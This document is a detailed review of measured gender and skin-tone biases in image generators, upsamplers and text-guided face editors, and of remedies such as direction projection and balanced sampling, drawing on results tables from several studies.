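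For example, suppose that leaning over a machine has a probability of 0.6 for men and 0.1 for women, and standing at its controls has a probability of 0.3 for both. The geometric means are about 0.24 for leaning over and 0.30 for standing, so the average makes standing at the controls more likely. Choosing one of the two prompts at random would make leaning over more likely, with a probability of 0.35 against 0.30.

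The remedy needs no further training and takes about 1.2 times as much computation. The table gives the gaps between women and men in standard deviations, before and after the remedy. Posture and activity include gaze, framing and objects, and expression and clothing include smiles, glasses and jewellery.

| Model | Posture and activity | Expression and clothing | Requested gender kept |
|---|---|---|---|
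| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 → 0.03 | 1.15 → 1.00 | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 → 0.02 | 1.42 → 1.05 | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.56 → 0.12 | 1.47 → 1.06 | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 → 0.14 | 1.59 → 1.21 | 100% |

The remedy cut the gap between women and men in posture and activity by 79% to 97%, but the gap in expression and clothing by only 13% to 28%. Expressions and accessories form later in image generation, after the model has returned to a single prompt. On FLUX.1-dev, the difference in smiling rates fell from 34.4 to 19.7 points. The surplus of men with glasses or a watch shrank by 31% to 100%, depending on the model, while the surplus of women with jewellery grew by 1 to 5 points.

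Even for posture, the 79% to 97% figure is favourable, because it comes from a score in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out. When Chakraborty and colleagues added up the job's contribution to each gap, ignoring direction, the remedy removed 58% to 72% of the total. Some of the remainder is random variation between pictures.

An older method, Fair Diffusion, shows why the direction of a gap matters. On Stable Diffusion 2.0 it reduced the score to 0.02, but by the stricter measure the gaps grew to 129% of their original size. It had reversed some of the gaps, for instance by giving the woman the mop and leaving the man idle.

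The remedy has side effects. It changed the apparent skin tone in about half of the pairs. Claude judged the gender unclear in 21% of the women's pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, up from 13%. The share of women shown performing a task rose by 3.4 to 10.2 points, but the gap in activity also closed partly because the share of men fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points. But the simpler approach of adding an instruction to the prompt removed only 14% to 18% of the gap that jobs contributed.

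### From a named emotion to a gender

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite direction, whether the emotion named in a prompt affects the gender of the generated face. The prompts were "A photorealistic portrait of a happy person, front-facing" and versions that replaced "happy" with each of five other emotions or left the word out. Eight models, four from Western and four from Chinese developers, each produced 1,000 faces per prompt, or 56,000 in total. The classifier FairFace then labelled each face as male or female.

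| Emotion in the prompt | Faces labelled male | Change from no emotion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – |
| Happy | 57.7% | +0.1 points |
| Fearful | 73.3% | +15.8 points |
| Sad | 73.9% | +16.3 points |
| Surprised | 79.5% | +22.0 points |
| Disgusted | 90.8% | +33.2 points |
| Angry | 95.4% | +37.9 points |

The models behind these averages differed widely. Without an emotion in the prompt, the share of women ranged from 3% in Proteus to 95% in SANA. SANA and Hunyuan-DiT together produced more than half of all the women in that condition, so they strongly influence the changes. A model that already produces almost only men has little room to shift further towards men. Even so, Wei and colleagues report that all four negative emotions moved the results towards men across the models.

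Psychological research cited by Wei and colleagues found that people associate anger and disgust more with men, and sadness and fear more with women. The image models instead shifted towards men for all four emotions. Wei and colleagues report that text-only language models mostly preserve the human distinction, and conclude that image models have learned a cruder association between negative emotions and male faces.

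Some of the human pattern remains, since anger and disgust shifted the results about twice as far as sadness and fear. The results do not divide simply into positive and negative emotions, because surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant, yet it produced more men than sadness or fear. Wei and colleagues suggest that more intense emotions may cause larger demographic shifts overall. This explains little about gender alone, because fear had almost the same effect as sadness, though it is usually classed as more intense.

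A simpler explanation might be that any emotion that removes the smile favours men. Suppose that when the prompt names no emotion, 98% of women and 96% of men smile, since nearly everyone does in the portraits from DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL. With 57.6% men overall, the smiling faces would be 57% male and the unsmiling ones 73% male, which is close to the measured results for happy, sad and fearful faces. Asking for happiness would change little because most faces already smile. However, these smiling rates are invented, and a prompt does more than select from a model's usual faces. Counting smiles in the portraits without a named emotion would test the idea.

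Age could also contribute. Adding "angry" to the prompt raised the share of faces that looked 40 to 59 years old from 7.5% to 53.8%. If older people in the training pictures are more often men, as in CelebA, a model that makes angry faces older will also make more of them male.

### Could the classifier have created the shift?

A lowered brow might lead a classifier to label a woman as a man. Wei and colleagues checked this by generating faces from prompts that named a gender and an emotion. For every emotion, FairFace labelled the gender of at least 97% of the women and 97% of the men correctly. If it mislabelled 3% of the women as men, the male share would rise by only 1.3 points, far less than it shifts for negative emotions. However, faces may be easier to classify when the prompt names a gender.

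The choice of classifier matters: on 40,000 generated faces whose prompts specified a gender, FairFace got the gender right 99.2% of the time and DeepFace only 81.3%. DeepFace's lower accuracy is a reason for caution about the surplus of men that Muñoz and colleagues found with it, although they studied a different kind of generator.

How Wei and colleagues selected faces could also have affected the results. They replaced any picture in which their software found no face, which happened most often with fear because some models drew people covering their faces with their hands. If those people were disproportionately women, the replacements would have raised the male share.

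In one test, prompts with the word "unhappy" produced nearly the same gender mix as prompts with "sad". The prompt's language made a large difference in one model, Kolors. For prompts without a named emotion, women made up 46.2% of its portraits when the request was in English, but 0.3% when it was in Chinese.

### Hidden prompts and unknown training data

Commercial services may change a prompt before the model receives it, so tests of these services measure the rewriting and the image model together. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) observed OpenAI doing this with DALL-E, which drew more women than men in almost all of the paper's tests. Leppälampi and colleagues got the opposite result from DALL-E 3, with women in only 39 of 311 usable pictures. Rewriting could also affect expressions, for example by adding a word such as "friendly" that leads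 the model to draw a smile.

The range of prompts is narrow as well. Chakraborty and colleagues used one sentence and 20 occupations, and Wei and colleagues used one sentence and six emotions. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday situations, but it measured which gender appeared, not how the models depicted a requested woman or man. The two detailed audits from 2026 also left out closed commercial systems. The commercial results above come from 2025 or earlier and may not describe current services.

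None of these studies shows whether the models exaggerate the gender differences in their training data, which the studies of bias shift in models without prompts tried to find out. That would require counting smiles, glasses and poses in the training pictures, many of which are not public. The DALL-E 2 audit used Google Images as its benchmark, but this is only a substitute for the training data. The gap in smiling between women and men is wider in generated pictures of people at work than in CelebA, but it might also be wide in web photographs of people at work.

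## What happens to a real person's photograph when it is reconstructed or edited?

A program that compresses, enlarges or edits a photograph can make a real person look like somebody else. This can happen more often to people in some groups than in others, even if the program works well on average. A text-to-image model that gives an invented woman a wider smile may misrepresent women in general, but it doesn't change how any particular person looks.

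### Four ways to compare groups

A tester can sort photographs into groups as broad as all women or as narrow as women with glasses, then compute four averages for each group:

- the reconstruction error;
- the loss of identity, usually the drop in similarity that a face-recognition program reports;
- the success rate of the requested edits;
- the number of side effects per edit.

A fair program would have the same four values for every group. Equal values don't make a program good, since one that ruined every face would also have them. Counting side effects also gives a slight change in hair colour the same weight as a change in apparent gender.

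Equal reconstruction error can even be the wrong goal if one group's photographs are harder to compress. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, therefore propose comparing how much each group loses by sharing a model with the other:

loss(Y, Z) = ‖Y − Z‖² − ‖Y − Ŷ‖².

Here Y is a group's photographs, Z is the shared model's reconstructions of them, and Ŷ is the best reconstructions possible from a model of the same size built for that group alone. Dividing by the number of photographs gives the average loss.

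Suppose a program can describe each picture with only one number. The right choice of number lets it reconstruct group B's pictures perfectly, but every choice is equally bad for group A's. Making the errors equal would make B's reconstructions worse without improving A's. With the choice that suits B, each group does as well as it would without sharing, so the loss is zero for both.

### How a low average error can hide a neglected group

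Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, of which 13 show women with glasses, and its group proportions are close to those in CelebA. Model 1 reconstructs all groups equally well. Model 2 is slightly better than Model 1 for most people but much worse for women with glasses.

| Group (invented figures) | Photographs | Error of model 1 | Error of model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without glasses | 567 | 10 | 9.8 |
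| Men without glasses | 368 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Men with glasses | 52 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Women with glasses | 13 | 10 | 20 |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 10 | 9.93 |

Training that minimises the average error selects model 2, even though model 2 doubles the error for women with glasses. Model 2 would keep the lower average until their error reached about 25. Real training adjusts one model in small steps rather than choosing between two finished ones, but each step involves the same trade-off.

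Model 2's average error is 10.03 for women and 9.80 for men, so a test that compared only women with men would almost miss the problem. Comparing people with and without glasses would give average errors of 11.84 and 9.80. The error of 20 appears only in a test that combines gender and glasses.

### Reconstruction of women's and men's faces

Samadi and colleagues studied principal component analysis, or PCA, which compresses a photograph by describing it as a mixture of a few fixed patterns. PCA uses the patterns that minimise the total squared error over all photographs. An autoencoder whose encoder and decoder contain only linear steps cannot achieve a lower error.

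PCA reconstructed women's faces with a higher average error than men's when applied to 42-by-42-pixel pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs. When PCA reduced each picture from 1,764 numbers to 20, the gap reached about 10% of the total error.

Samadi and colleagues drew 20 samples of 1,000 faces in which women and men were equally likely, and the gap remained on average, so a shortage of women in the data does not explain it. Loss, the error added by using the same patterns for both groups, was also much higher on average for women than for men, so the gap doesn't arise only because women's photographs are harder to compress.

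Those pictures were tiny, and the method was much simpler than a modern face model. But *Gone With the Bits* (2025) also found unequal errors in nine neural compression models, including VAEs, GANs and diffusion models. It tested them on heavily compressed faces and compared racial groups, not women and men. The models often failed to preserve the skin and hair types of African people and the eye types of Asian people. Training on equal numbers of people from each racial group did not eliminate the problem either.

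Diffusion models produced very realistic faces in that test but made the bias worse for African skin types. Viewers can see that a blurry reconstruction is missing detail, but a sharp face with the wrong skin tone looks like an accurate photograph.

### Faces that a generator has rarely seen

Inversion can fail in a similar way, because it looks for a person's likeness among the faces a generator can produce. Shen and colleagues noticed that their inversions in *InterFaceGAN* tended to produce Western-looking faces. An edit then starts from a face that has already changed, so comparing the edited picture only with the reconstruction would miss this error.

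Better inversion may avoid much of the problem. *Near Perfect GAN Inversion* (2022) reports nearly identical copies of photographs, including hairstyles, facial tattoos and jewellery absent from the generator's training set. Its method also worked on people from groups under-represented in that set. This would mean a generator can represent more faces than earlier searches found. Showing that inversion is fair would also require comparing average errors between groups, since a method could produce a few good copies and still fail more often for some people.

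Programs that produce a detailed face from a blurry picture or a sketch rely even more on their training data. Tanjim, Singh and colleagues studied one such program, pSp, in *Debiasing Image-to-Image Translation Models* (2022). Its encoder turns the input into a code for StyleGAN2. They trained a classifier to detect traits and compared its performance on real CelebA-HQ photographs and on pSp's outputs. The F1 score in the table combines missed and false detections, with 1 being perfect.

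| Trait | Share of CelebA-HQ | F1 on photographs | F1 on generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldness | 2.4% | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Hat | 3.6% | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Eyeglasses | 4.9% | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Male | 36.9% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Heavy make-up | 45.7% | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Smiling | 47.0% | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The reconstructions nearly always kept smiles and apparent gender but almost always lost glasses. If the classifier made no false detections, an F1 score of 0.10 would mean that pSp kept about one pair of glasses in 20. The glasses were clearly visible in the inputs, so the inputs contained the information needed to reproduce them.

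Tanjim and colleagues attribute the failures to how rare the traits are. But baldness is rarer than glasses and survived much better, so rarity evidently matters less for some traits than for others.

No published test appears to measure how well such programs reconstruct women with glasses in particular, or how their results vary with combinations of gender and expression or head pose. The table above lists glasses and gender in separate rows, so a failure confined to women with glasses would not stand out. A direct test would use equal numbers of women and men with and without glasses, then measure the error, the likeness, and whether the reconstruction keeps the glasses and apparent gender.

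### How missing detail can change a person's gender

A very small picture of a face may fit both a woman and a man. An upsampler, a program that enlarges the picture and fills in detail, then has to rely on the faces it saw in training. If it weighs the evidence correctly, the odds are

odds(woman after seeing the picture) = strength of evidence × odds(woman in similar training pictures).

Because of this, the coupling between glasses and gender matters for women who wear glasses. Suppose a blurry face is twice as likely to arise from a woman's photograph as from a man's. Among CelebA faces without glasses, about 61% are women, so the odds that the person is a woman are 2 × 61/39, a probability of 76%. Among faces with glasses, only 21% are women, so the odds are 2 × 21/79, a probability of 35%. An upsampler that always drew the more probable face would reconstruct a woman with glasses as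 a man, even though the rest of her face looked more like a woman's.

This calculation is hypothetical, but an experiment on gender alone found the predicted kind of shift. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Combating Attribute Bias for Face Restoration*, trained upsamplers on three selections of 41,350 FFHQ pictures, in which men made up 20%, 50% or 80%. They tested them on 260 CelebA-HQ faces, half of them women, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. A classifier's average confidence that the restored faces were male was 0.46 after training on 20% men, about 0.5 after 50% and 0.56 after 80%.

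Raising the share of men by 60 percentage points moved the average confidence by only 10 points. At this resolution, the input still restricts what the upsampler can plausibly draw. Li and colleagues found that changes in apparent gender became much more common as the input shrank. In one example at 16 by 16 pixels, three programs turned a teenage girl into a middle-aged man.

On 3,000 CelebA-HQ faces, the classifier gave the restored face a different gender from the original in 2.9% to 14.2% of cases, depending on the program. Some of these disagreements may be classifier errors. The rate was 14.4% for ordinary enlargement, which adds no facial detail, presumably because the classifier often misjudged blurry faces. The rates combine women and men, so they don't show whether gender changed more often for one group.

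*Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that upsamplers trained on a deliberately skewed collection of face images failed to reconstruct people from minority groups.

### Likeness, success and side effects in text-guided editing

A text-guided editor starts with a sharp photograph, so it doesn't have to infer who is in it. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner tested six such editors: Nano Banana, Qwen-Edit, Bagel-Edit, Flux-Dev, Kontext-Pro and SeedEdit 3.0. They used 549 photographs from CelebA and 517 from CelebSET, which has labels for skin tone as well as gender.

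Each editor applied 35 fixed sequences of four instructions to each photograph, such as adding rectangular glasses and then a knit hat. The sequences covered hair, accessories and head or gaze direction. SeedEdit edited only the CelebSET pictures. The experiment produced about a million images.

The team excluded edits to facial expression because they are hard to judge, so the experiment did not test whether adding or removing a smile still changes apparent gender. They also excluded make-up edits.

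A face-recognition program measured identity by comparing each picture with other photographs of the same celebrity and keeping the highest similarity. The loss of identity is the percentage drop from the original photograph's score, averaged over the four edits. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how well the editor followed the instruction and how little else it changed. The lower of these two scores was used as the measure of success, so it can also reflect unwanted changes to the picture.

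The count of side effects relies on Gemini's descriptions of eight traits before and after each edit: hair colour, hair type, hairstyle, moustache, beard, hat, glasses and head position. These traits have 35 categories in total, such as red hair or a goatee. A table has one row for each category as a request and one column for each category as an unrequested change. If a user asks for red hair and also gets stubble, the count rises by one where the red hair row meets the stubble column.

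This table shows which traits change together. When asked for a bob, for example, several editors also straightened the hair. But the table does not track apparent gender, so if new glasses made a woman look more masculine without changing her hair or giving her a beard, the count would be zero.

The next table gives the CelebA results for accessories and head position, with the figure for women before the figure for men.

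| Edit and model | Loss of identity (%) | Success score (0–100) | Side effects per 100 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessories: Kontext-Pro | 25.0 / 25.8 | 73.4 / 73.5 | 8.6 / 14.9 |
| Accessories: Nano Banana | 32.8 / 34.5 | 85.6 / 83.7 | 6.8 / 15.0 |
| Accessories: Bagel-Edit | 26.8 / 28.1 | 88.0 / 87.5 | 6.0 / 11.7 |
| Accessories: Qwen-Edit | 27.0 / 29.1 | 80.9 / 78.6 | 11.7 / 16.2 |
| Accessories: Flux-Dev | 89.7 / 89.4 | 34.1 / 33.2 | 57.1 / 82.5 |
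| Head position: Kontext-Pro | 39.1 / 35.5 | 46.5 / 48.6 | 12.1 / 21.9 |
| Head position: Nano Banana | 32.0 / 33.0 | 61.9 / 63.4 | 10.5 / 9.8 |
| Head position: Bagel-Edit | 55.2 / 50.2 | 60.2 / 58.8 | 12.0 / 16.1 |
| Head position: Qwen-Edit | 50.8 / 43.6 | 68.7 / 66.1 | 14.7 / 26.4 |
| Head position: Flux-Dev | 90.0 / 89.2 | 30.1 / 33.0 | 33.8 / 65.3 |

Whether women or men fare worse depends on the measure. When Qwen-Edit turned heads, women lost more of their likeness, but edits of men had almost twice as many side effects. Success scores were similar for both. Flux-Dev preserved identity about equally poorly for women and men because it destroyed nearly everyone's likeness.

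Edited photographs lose more of women's identity than men's only with certain editors and kinds of edit. When the edit involved accessories, four of the five editors preserved women's likeness slightly better than men's. Women's larger loss in head-position edits recurred on CelebSET with Qwen-Edit and Kontext-Pro, but not with Bagel-Edit. On that dataset, Qwen-Edit also preserved women's identity less well than men's in every other kind of edit.

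### Is the loss of identity the editor's fault?

Face-recognition programs can also make mistakes, especially with turned heads. Nair and colleagues checked for this by comparing the similarity scores of unedited photographs. On CelebA, the averages were almost identical for women (96.85%) and men (96.79%), and nearly the same for faces with and without glasses or hats. The team concluded that any bias in identity preservation must come from the editors.

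However, the team had kept only CelebA photographs with scores above 95%, so large differences between groups could hardly appear. The check also can't show how well the program recognises women and men after they turn their heads.

Qwen-Edit's slightly higher success score for women suggests another explanation. If it turned women's heads further, as instructed, their faces would be harder to match even with their features perfectly preserved. Testing the recognition program on real photographs of the same people at the same angles would separate this effect from a real loss of likeness.

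### Do beards make side effects on men easier to count?

Edited photos of men had more side effects than edited photos of women in 19 of the 20 combinations of editor and type of edit on CelebA. The exception was Nano Banana's edits of head position, where the small difference was not statistically significant.

The choice of tracked traits probably contributes to this gap. Two of the eight traits, and 10 of the 35 categories, concern facial hair. Reshaping a man's beard therefore counts as a change, but altering a woman's lipstick, eyebrows or earrings does not. Women usually have no facial hair to alter, though an editor can add a beard by mistake.

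If every trait changed equally often and facial hair could change only on men, men would have 1.33 times as many side effects as women (8/6). The actual ratio was higher in all 19 combinations, reaching 2.2 for Nano Banana's accessory edits. Facial hair could still explain the whole gap if editors changed it more often than other traits. Kontext-Pro's hair edits caused 25.5 side effects per 100 instructions on men and 14.7 on women, so facial hair would have to account for 42% of the side effects on men to explain that gap.

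The paper's appendices list the requests that produced the largest gender gaps, which include curly, straight and brown hair as well as beanies and cowboy hats. The gap therefore isn't limited to requests for moustaches or beards. But a request for curly hair could still change a man's beard as a side effect. Recounting the side effects without the moustache and beard columns would show whether such changes explain the gap, but the appendices don't include that recount.

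Age probably explains only a small part of the gap between men and women. Kontext-Pro produced 24.8 side effects per 100 hair instructions on older faces and 17.8 on younger ones, and CelebA's men are older on average. If the sample had the same mix of age and gender as CelebA, the age difference would account for about one of the almost 11 extra side effects per 100 instructions for men.

Gemini's errors could also widen or narrow the gap. In a comparison on 300 images, it agreed with human annotators on 80% of the traits. Its errors must often repeat from one picture to the next, because random errors alone would produce more than two false side effects per edit, while most editors averaged about 0.2 side effects in total. Nair and colleagues did not report agreement separately for women and men, so it is unknown whether Gemini misreads men's beards more often than women's hair.

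Skin tone also made a large difference. On CelebSET, dark-skinned men had the most side effects in 23 of 24 combinations of editor and type of edit. The exception was Nano Banana's accessory edits, where dark-skinned women had the most. Although there were thousands of edited pictures, the sample included only 16 dark-skinned men and 15 dark-skinned women, so a few individuals could strongly affect the averages.

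### Unrequested changes in gender and skin tone

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked directly for changes in apparent gender. They selected 84 portraits from FairFace, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. They then applied 20 instructions to each portrait using three editing models with downloadable weights, FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, which produced 5,040 pictures. The instructions described a role or situation, such as a senior executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user, and none mentioned gender or race.

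Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini scored the change in gender from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Their average scores were low, at 1.20 for Qwen-Image-Edit, 1.28 for Step1X-Edit and 1.41 for FLUX.2-dev. Human raters scored a sample of 500 pictures similarly, with averages of 1.34 to 1.50.

The average can be low even when some pictures change seriously. An average of 1.41 could mean that 41% of the pictures changed very subtly, or that about 10% changed completely. Seo and colleagues report the share of pictures that showed at least an ambiguous change of race (8% to 13%, depending on the editor), but not the share for gender. They also don't separate women's portraits from men's, so the averages don't show which group's apparent gender changed more.

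Many of the instructions combined a role with an expression, such as a serious look for a military strategist. A change in gender presentation could come from the role, the clothes or the expression. The experiment therefore doesn't fill the gap left when Nair and colleagues excluded expressions.

Skin tone changed much more often. According to the two AI judges, skin was lighter than in the original in 62% to 71% of the pictures. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people.

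The method of combining the two judges' scores probably inflated these figures, because it rounded half points up. On the skin-tone scale, 2 means slightly darker, 3 means no change and 4 means slightly lighter. When one judge gave a 3 and the other a 4, the average of 3.5 became 4, which counted as lightening. When they gave a 2 and a 3, the average of 2.5 became 3, which counted as no change.

Human raters saw less lightening than the AI judges did. On the same 500 pictures, the human averages were 3.18 to 3.22 and the AI averages were 3.46 to 3.64. The human raters still found significant differences between racial groups, so the inequality between groups is better established than the overall rate of lightening.

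### A test of occupations that mostly tested pronouns

Seo and colleagues also gave two of the editors pairs of photographs, one of a woman and one of a man of the same race and age group. They used 50 prompts from WinoBias, a set of sentences for testing gender stereotypes in language. Each sentence mentions an occupation that people associate with one gender. The result matched the stereotype in 84% of cases for FLUX.2-dev and 86% for Qwen-Image-Edit.

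These rates are weak evidence of stereotyping, because 40 of the 50 sentences contain a pronoun that matches the stereotype, such as "he" for a carpenter or "she" for a nurse. An editor that followed every pronoun and chose at random in the other 10 sentences would match the stereotype 90% of the time without associating any occupation with a gender.

The paired photographs are another problem. Most of the sentences describe two people, and the editor receives pictures of a woman and a man, so it could give the man the role described with "he" without changing anyone's apparent gender. A clearer test would edit one photograph at a time and use sentences without pronouns, as the main experiment did.

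### Who bears the cost

Neither team asked the people in the photographs, or users of editing apps, how unwanted changes affected them. Nair and colleagues used pictures of celebrities, and Seo and colleagues asked paid raters to judge strangers. The harms described here are therefore inferences from the measured changes and from how people use such pictures, not reports from people affected.

The person pictured is harmed most directly. Someone who wants a professional portrait may receive one with lighter skin or altered features, then use it to represent themselves to employers or friends. These changes are easy to miss because the picture still looks realistic and contains the requested edit. A friend or colleague who edits the photograph may be even less likely to notice them.

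People who do notice have to spend time on corrections. Suppose that removing each side effect takes one more instruction, which causes new side effects at the same rate, r. A single request then takes

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

instructions on average. In Qwen-Edit's sequences of mixed edits on CelebSET, r was 0.52 for dark-skinned men and 0.32 for light-skinned men. By this estimate, 100 requests would require about 109 corrections for dark-skinned men and 46 for light-skinned men. The actual numbers would be lower if users ignored minor changes.

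Corrections can also reduce the likeness further. In Nair and colleagues' test, similarity to the person fell after every edit, with the largest drop after the first. They advise against making more than three or four edits in a row. Starting again from the original photograph avoids the accumulated loss but discards any edits that worked.

A user can instead describe the features that the editor should preserve, such as skin tone and nose shape. Seo and colleagues point out that this makes more work for the people whose appearance editors are more likely to change. In their test, such descriptions also lowered the average success score by 0.43 points on the five-point scale.

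Upsampling can harm someone who never chose to use the program. Li and colleagues mention surveillance and criminal investigations as possible applications of upsampling. If a program turns a blurry picture of a woman into a sharp picture of a man, investigators may rule out the right person or suspect a man who resembles the invented face.

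## How can the couplings be removed, and what does removal cost?

Correcting the direction of an edit can remove most of its measured effect on apparent gender without retraining the model, but the corrected edit is often weaker and may change another trait instead. Other remedies rebalance the faces that a model generates or restrict an edit to one part of the photograph. Most of the evidence comes from older generators, and much less comes from text-guided editors.

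### Subtracting gender from an edit

Shen and colleagues use projection, which subtracts from one direction its component along another:

n_new = n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂.

In the GAN trained on CelebA-HQ, the glasses and gender directions have a cosine of 0.52. Subtracting 0.52 times the gender direction from the glasses direction gives a corrected glasses direction that is perpendicular to gender and has length √(1 − 0.52²) ≈ 0.85.

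At the same strength setting, the corrected edit moves a face's code only 73% (1 − 0.52²) as far along the original glasses direction as the uncorrected edit does. Multiplying the strength by 1.37 restores the full movement in that direction, but the code then moves 17% further overall than in the uncorrected edit. Shen and colleagues found that a face stops looking like the same person if its code moves too far.

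Subtracting gender from the glasses direction also removes much of its age component, because the age and gender directions overlap. The cosine between glasses and age falls from 0.38 to about 0.15. To remove both completely, a program has to subtract the projection onto the plane that contains the age and gender directions, which leaves about 84% of the glasses direction's original length. Subtracting gender and then age would put a little gender back, because those two directions are not perpendicular.

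In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, editing gender while holding glasses and age fixed made part of the hair blend into the background. They attribute this to the overlap between hair and gender, and suggest holding the background fixed as well.

Projection changes almost nothing when two directions are already perpendicular. This is the case in StyleGAN's intermediate space, where making a face older can still add glasses. Projection can also weaken an edit when two traits overlap, according to *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*. For example, raised cheeks and raised mouth corners normally occur together in a smile. Projection separates them completely, while estimating one direction with the labels for the other held fixed can keep a small, anatomically plausible overlap. The paper therefore uses trial and error to choose which traits to project out.

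Prabhu and colleagues base their correction on the links between labels instead of the angles between directions:

v_new = vᵢ − μ Σ wᵢₖvₖ.

Here vᵢ is the vector for the requested trait, the vₖ are the vectors for traits linked to it in their Ising model, wᵢₖ is the strength of each link, and μ sets the overall strength of the correction. In their examples, the uncorrected lipstick vector also added make-up, blonde hair and feminine features, while the corrected vector added lipstick and largely preserved each person's apparent gender and race.

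The only evidence is example pictures, and Prabhu and colleagues chose a μ between 0.1 and 0.2 because those results looked best. The correction also does not account for how much of a linked trait the vector contains. If two labels are linked in the data but their vectors are perpendicular, subtracting one vector from the other creates a new side effect in the opposite direction.

### Balancing generated faces before finding a direction

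White balanced photographs before computing his smile vector. In *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2022), Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues balanced a generator's output instead. They generated a million faces with PGGAN, labelled them with a classifier and discarded those with uncertain labels. Glasses, gender, smiling and age give 16 combinations, and they drew about 62 faces from each. Like White, they then used the difference between two average codes as the direction for each trait.

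The team then edited 2,000 faces and scored them again. The first figure in each table cell is the change in the requested trait's score, and the second is the average change in the other three traits' scores.

| Edited trait | No correction | Projection | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.386 / 0.205 | 0.231 / 0.055 | 0.286 / 0.038 |
| Gender | 0.519 / 0.118 | 0.420 / 0.018 | 0.448 / 0.041 |
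| Smiling | 0.386 / 0.034 | 0.381 / 0.015 | 0.370 / 0.013 |
| Age | 0.142 / 0.125 | 0.115 / 0.055 | 0.129 / 0.072 |

For glasses edits, balancing removed 81% of the side effects and reduced the edit's strength by 26%, while projection removed 73% of the side effects and reduced the strength by 40%. For gender and age edits, projection left smaller side effects than balancing but weakened the edits more. Smile edits had few side effects to begin with, and correcting them barely weakened the edits.

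The 40% loss for glasses is larger than the 16% to 29% expected from the angles in Shen and colleagues' version of the model. This may be because the classifier detects glasses more confidently on older, more masculine faces, so an edit that no longer ages or masculinises the face scores lower.

Balancing the sample accounts for only part of the improvement. In the uncorrected method, the team found each direction by fitting a boundary between codes. When they fitted the same kind of boundary to the balanced sample, the side effects of adding glasses fell from 0.205 to 0.118. Replacing the boundary with a difference of averages reduced them further, to 0.038.

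Balancing can also help where projection can't. In StyleGAN's intermediate space, it roughly halved the side effects of gender edits, from 0.140 to 0.073, and made the edits stronger. But in StyleGAN2's intermediate space, it increased the side effects of age edits from 0.021 to 0.055.

The same classifier labelled the balanced faces and scored the edits, so these tests could miss a coupling in the classifier itself.

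### Adapting the direction to each face

A single direction for glasses may not describe every way in which a generator draws them. Han, Yang and Fu (2021), in *Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search*, therefore calculate a direction for the particular face:

d(z) = ∇f(G(z)) / ‖∇f(G(z))‖,

where f is a classifier's score for the trait and ∇ gives the change in the code that raises this score fastest. To make a person look older without adding glasses, their program combines the general age direction (weight 0.75) with the one for this face (0.25). It then projects out this face's own glasses direction, moves the code a small step and calculates everything again.

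Han and colleagues asked 100 people which edited pictures looked natural, showed the requested change and preserved the trait meant to stay the same. On average, participants were satisfied with 69.7% of the new method's results and 62.1% of InterFaceGAN's. The difference was much larger for gender edits meant to preserve the expression, at 76.4% against 51.9%.

This comparison was made in StyleGAN's intermediate space, where InterFaceGAN's projection has little effect, so the advantage might be smaller elsewhere. The method also failed to make the requested change when it used only the individual face, without the general direction.

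### Smiles, glasses and hats in a diffusion model

Projection has similar strengths and weaknesses in a diffusion model. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) studied one trained on CelebA. At each denoising step, its network compresses the unfinished picture into a smaller set of internal values, which the team treated as the latent code. They computed directions from generated faces with very high and very low classifier scores, then used projection to separate the directions.

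They tested the edits with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. They edited 100 random faces and repeated the experiment ten times. Each cell shows the average change in a trait's score before and after projection.

| Edit | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.03 |
| Glasses | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.68 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.14 → 0.36 |
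| Age | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.16 | 0.18 → 0.04 |
| Gender | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.39 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| Hat | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.39 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.02 | 0.66 → 0.02 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

Projection cut the effect of a glasses edit on gender from 0.66 to 0.07, and the effect of a smile edit from 0.31 to 0.09. But the corrected glasses edit raised the hat score almost as much as the glasses score (0.36 compared with 0.38). Making a face older still added glasses nearly as strongly as before. The gender edit also became about 40% weaker.

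The columns are not directly comparable. CLIP classified images for gender as "A man" or "A woman", which exclude each other. It classified them for glasses as "A person wearing glasses" or "A person", and a picture of someone with glasses fits both. The original glasses edit therefore didn't necessarily change gender twice as much as it changed glasses.

Before projection, the gender score changed by 0.66 in four of the five edits. This could mean that these edits made nearly every face look like the same gender, after which the score could hardly change further. If so, the table may understate the original coupling. A test with weaker edits would avoid this problem.

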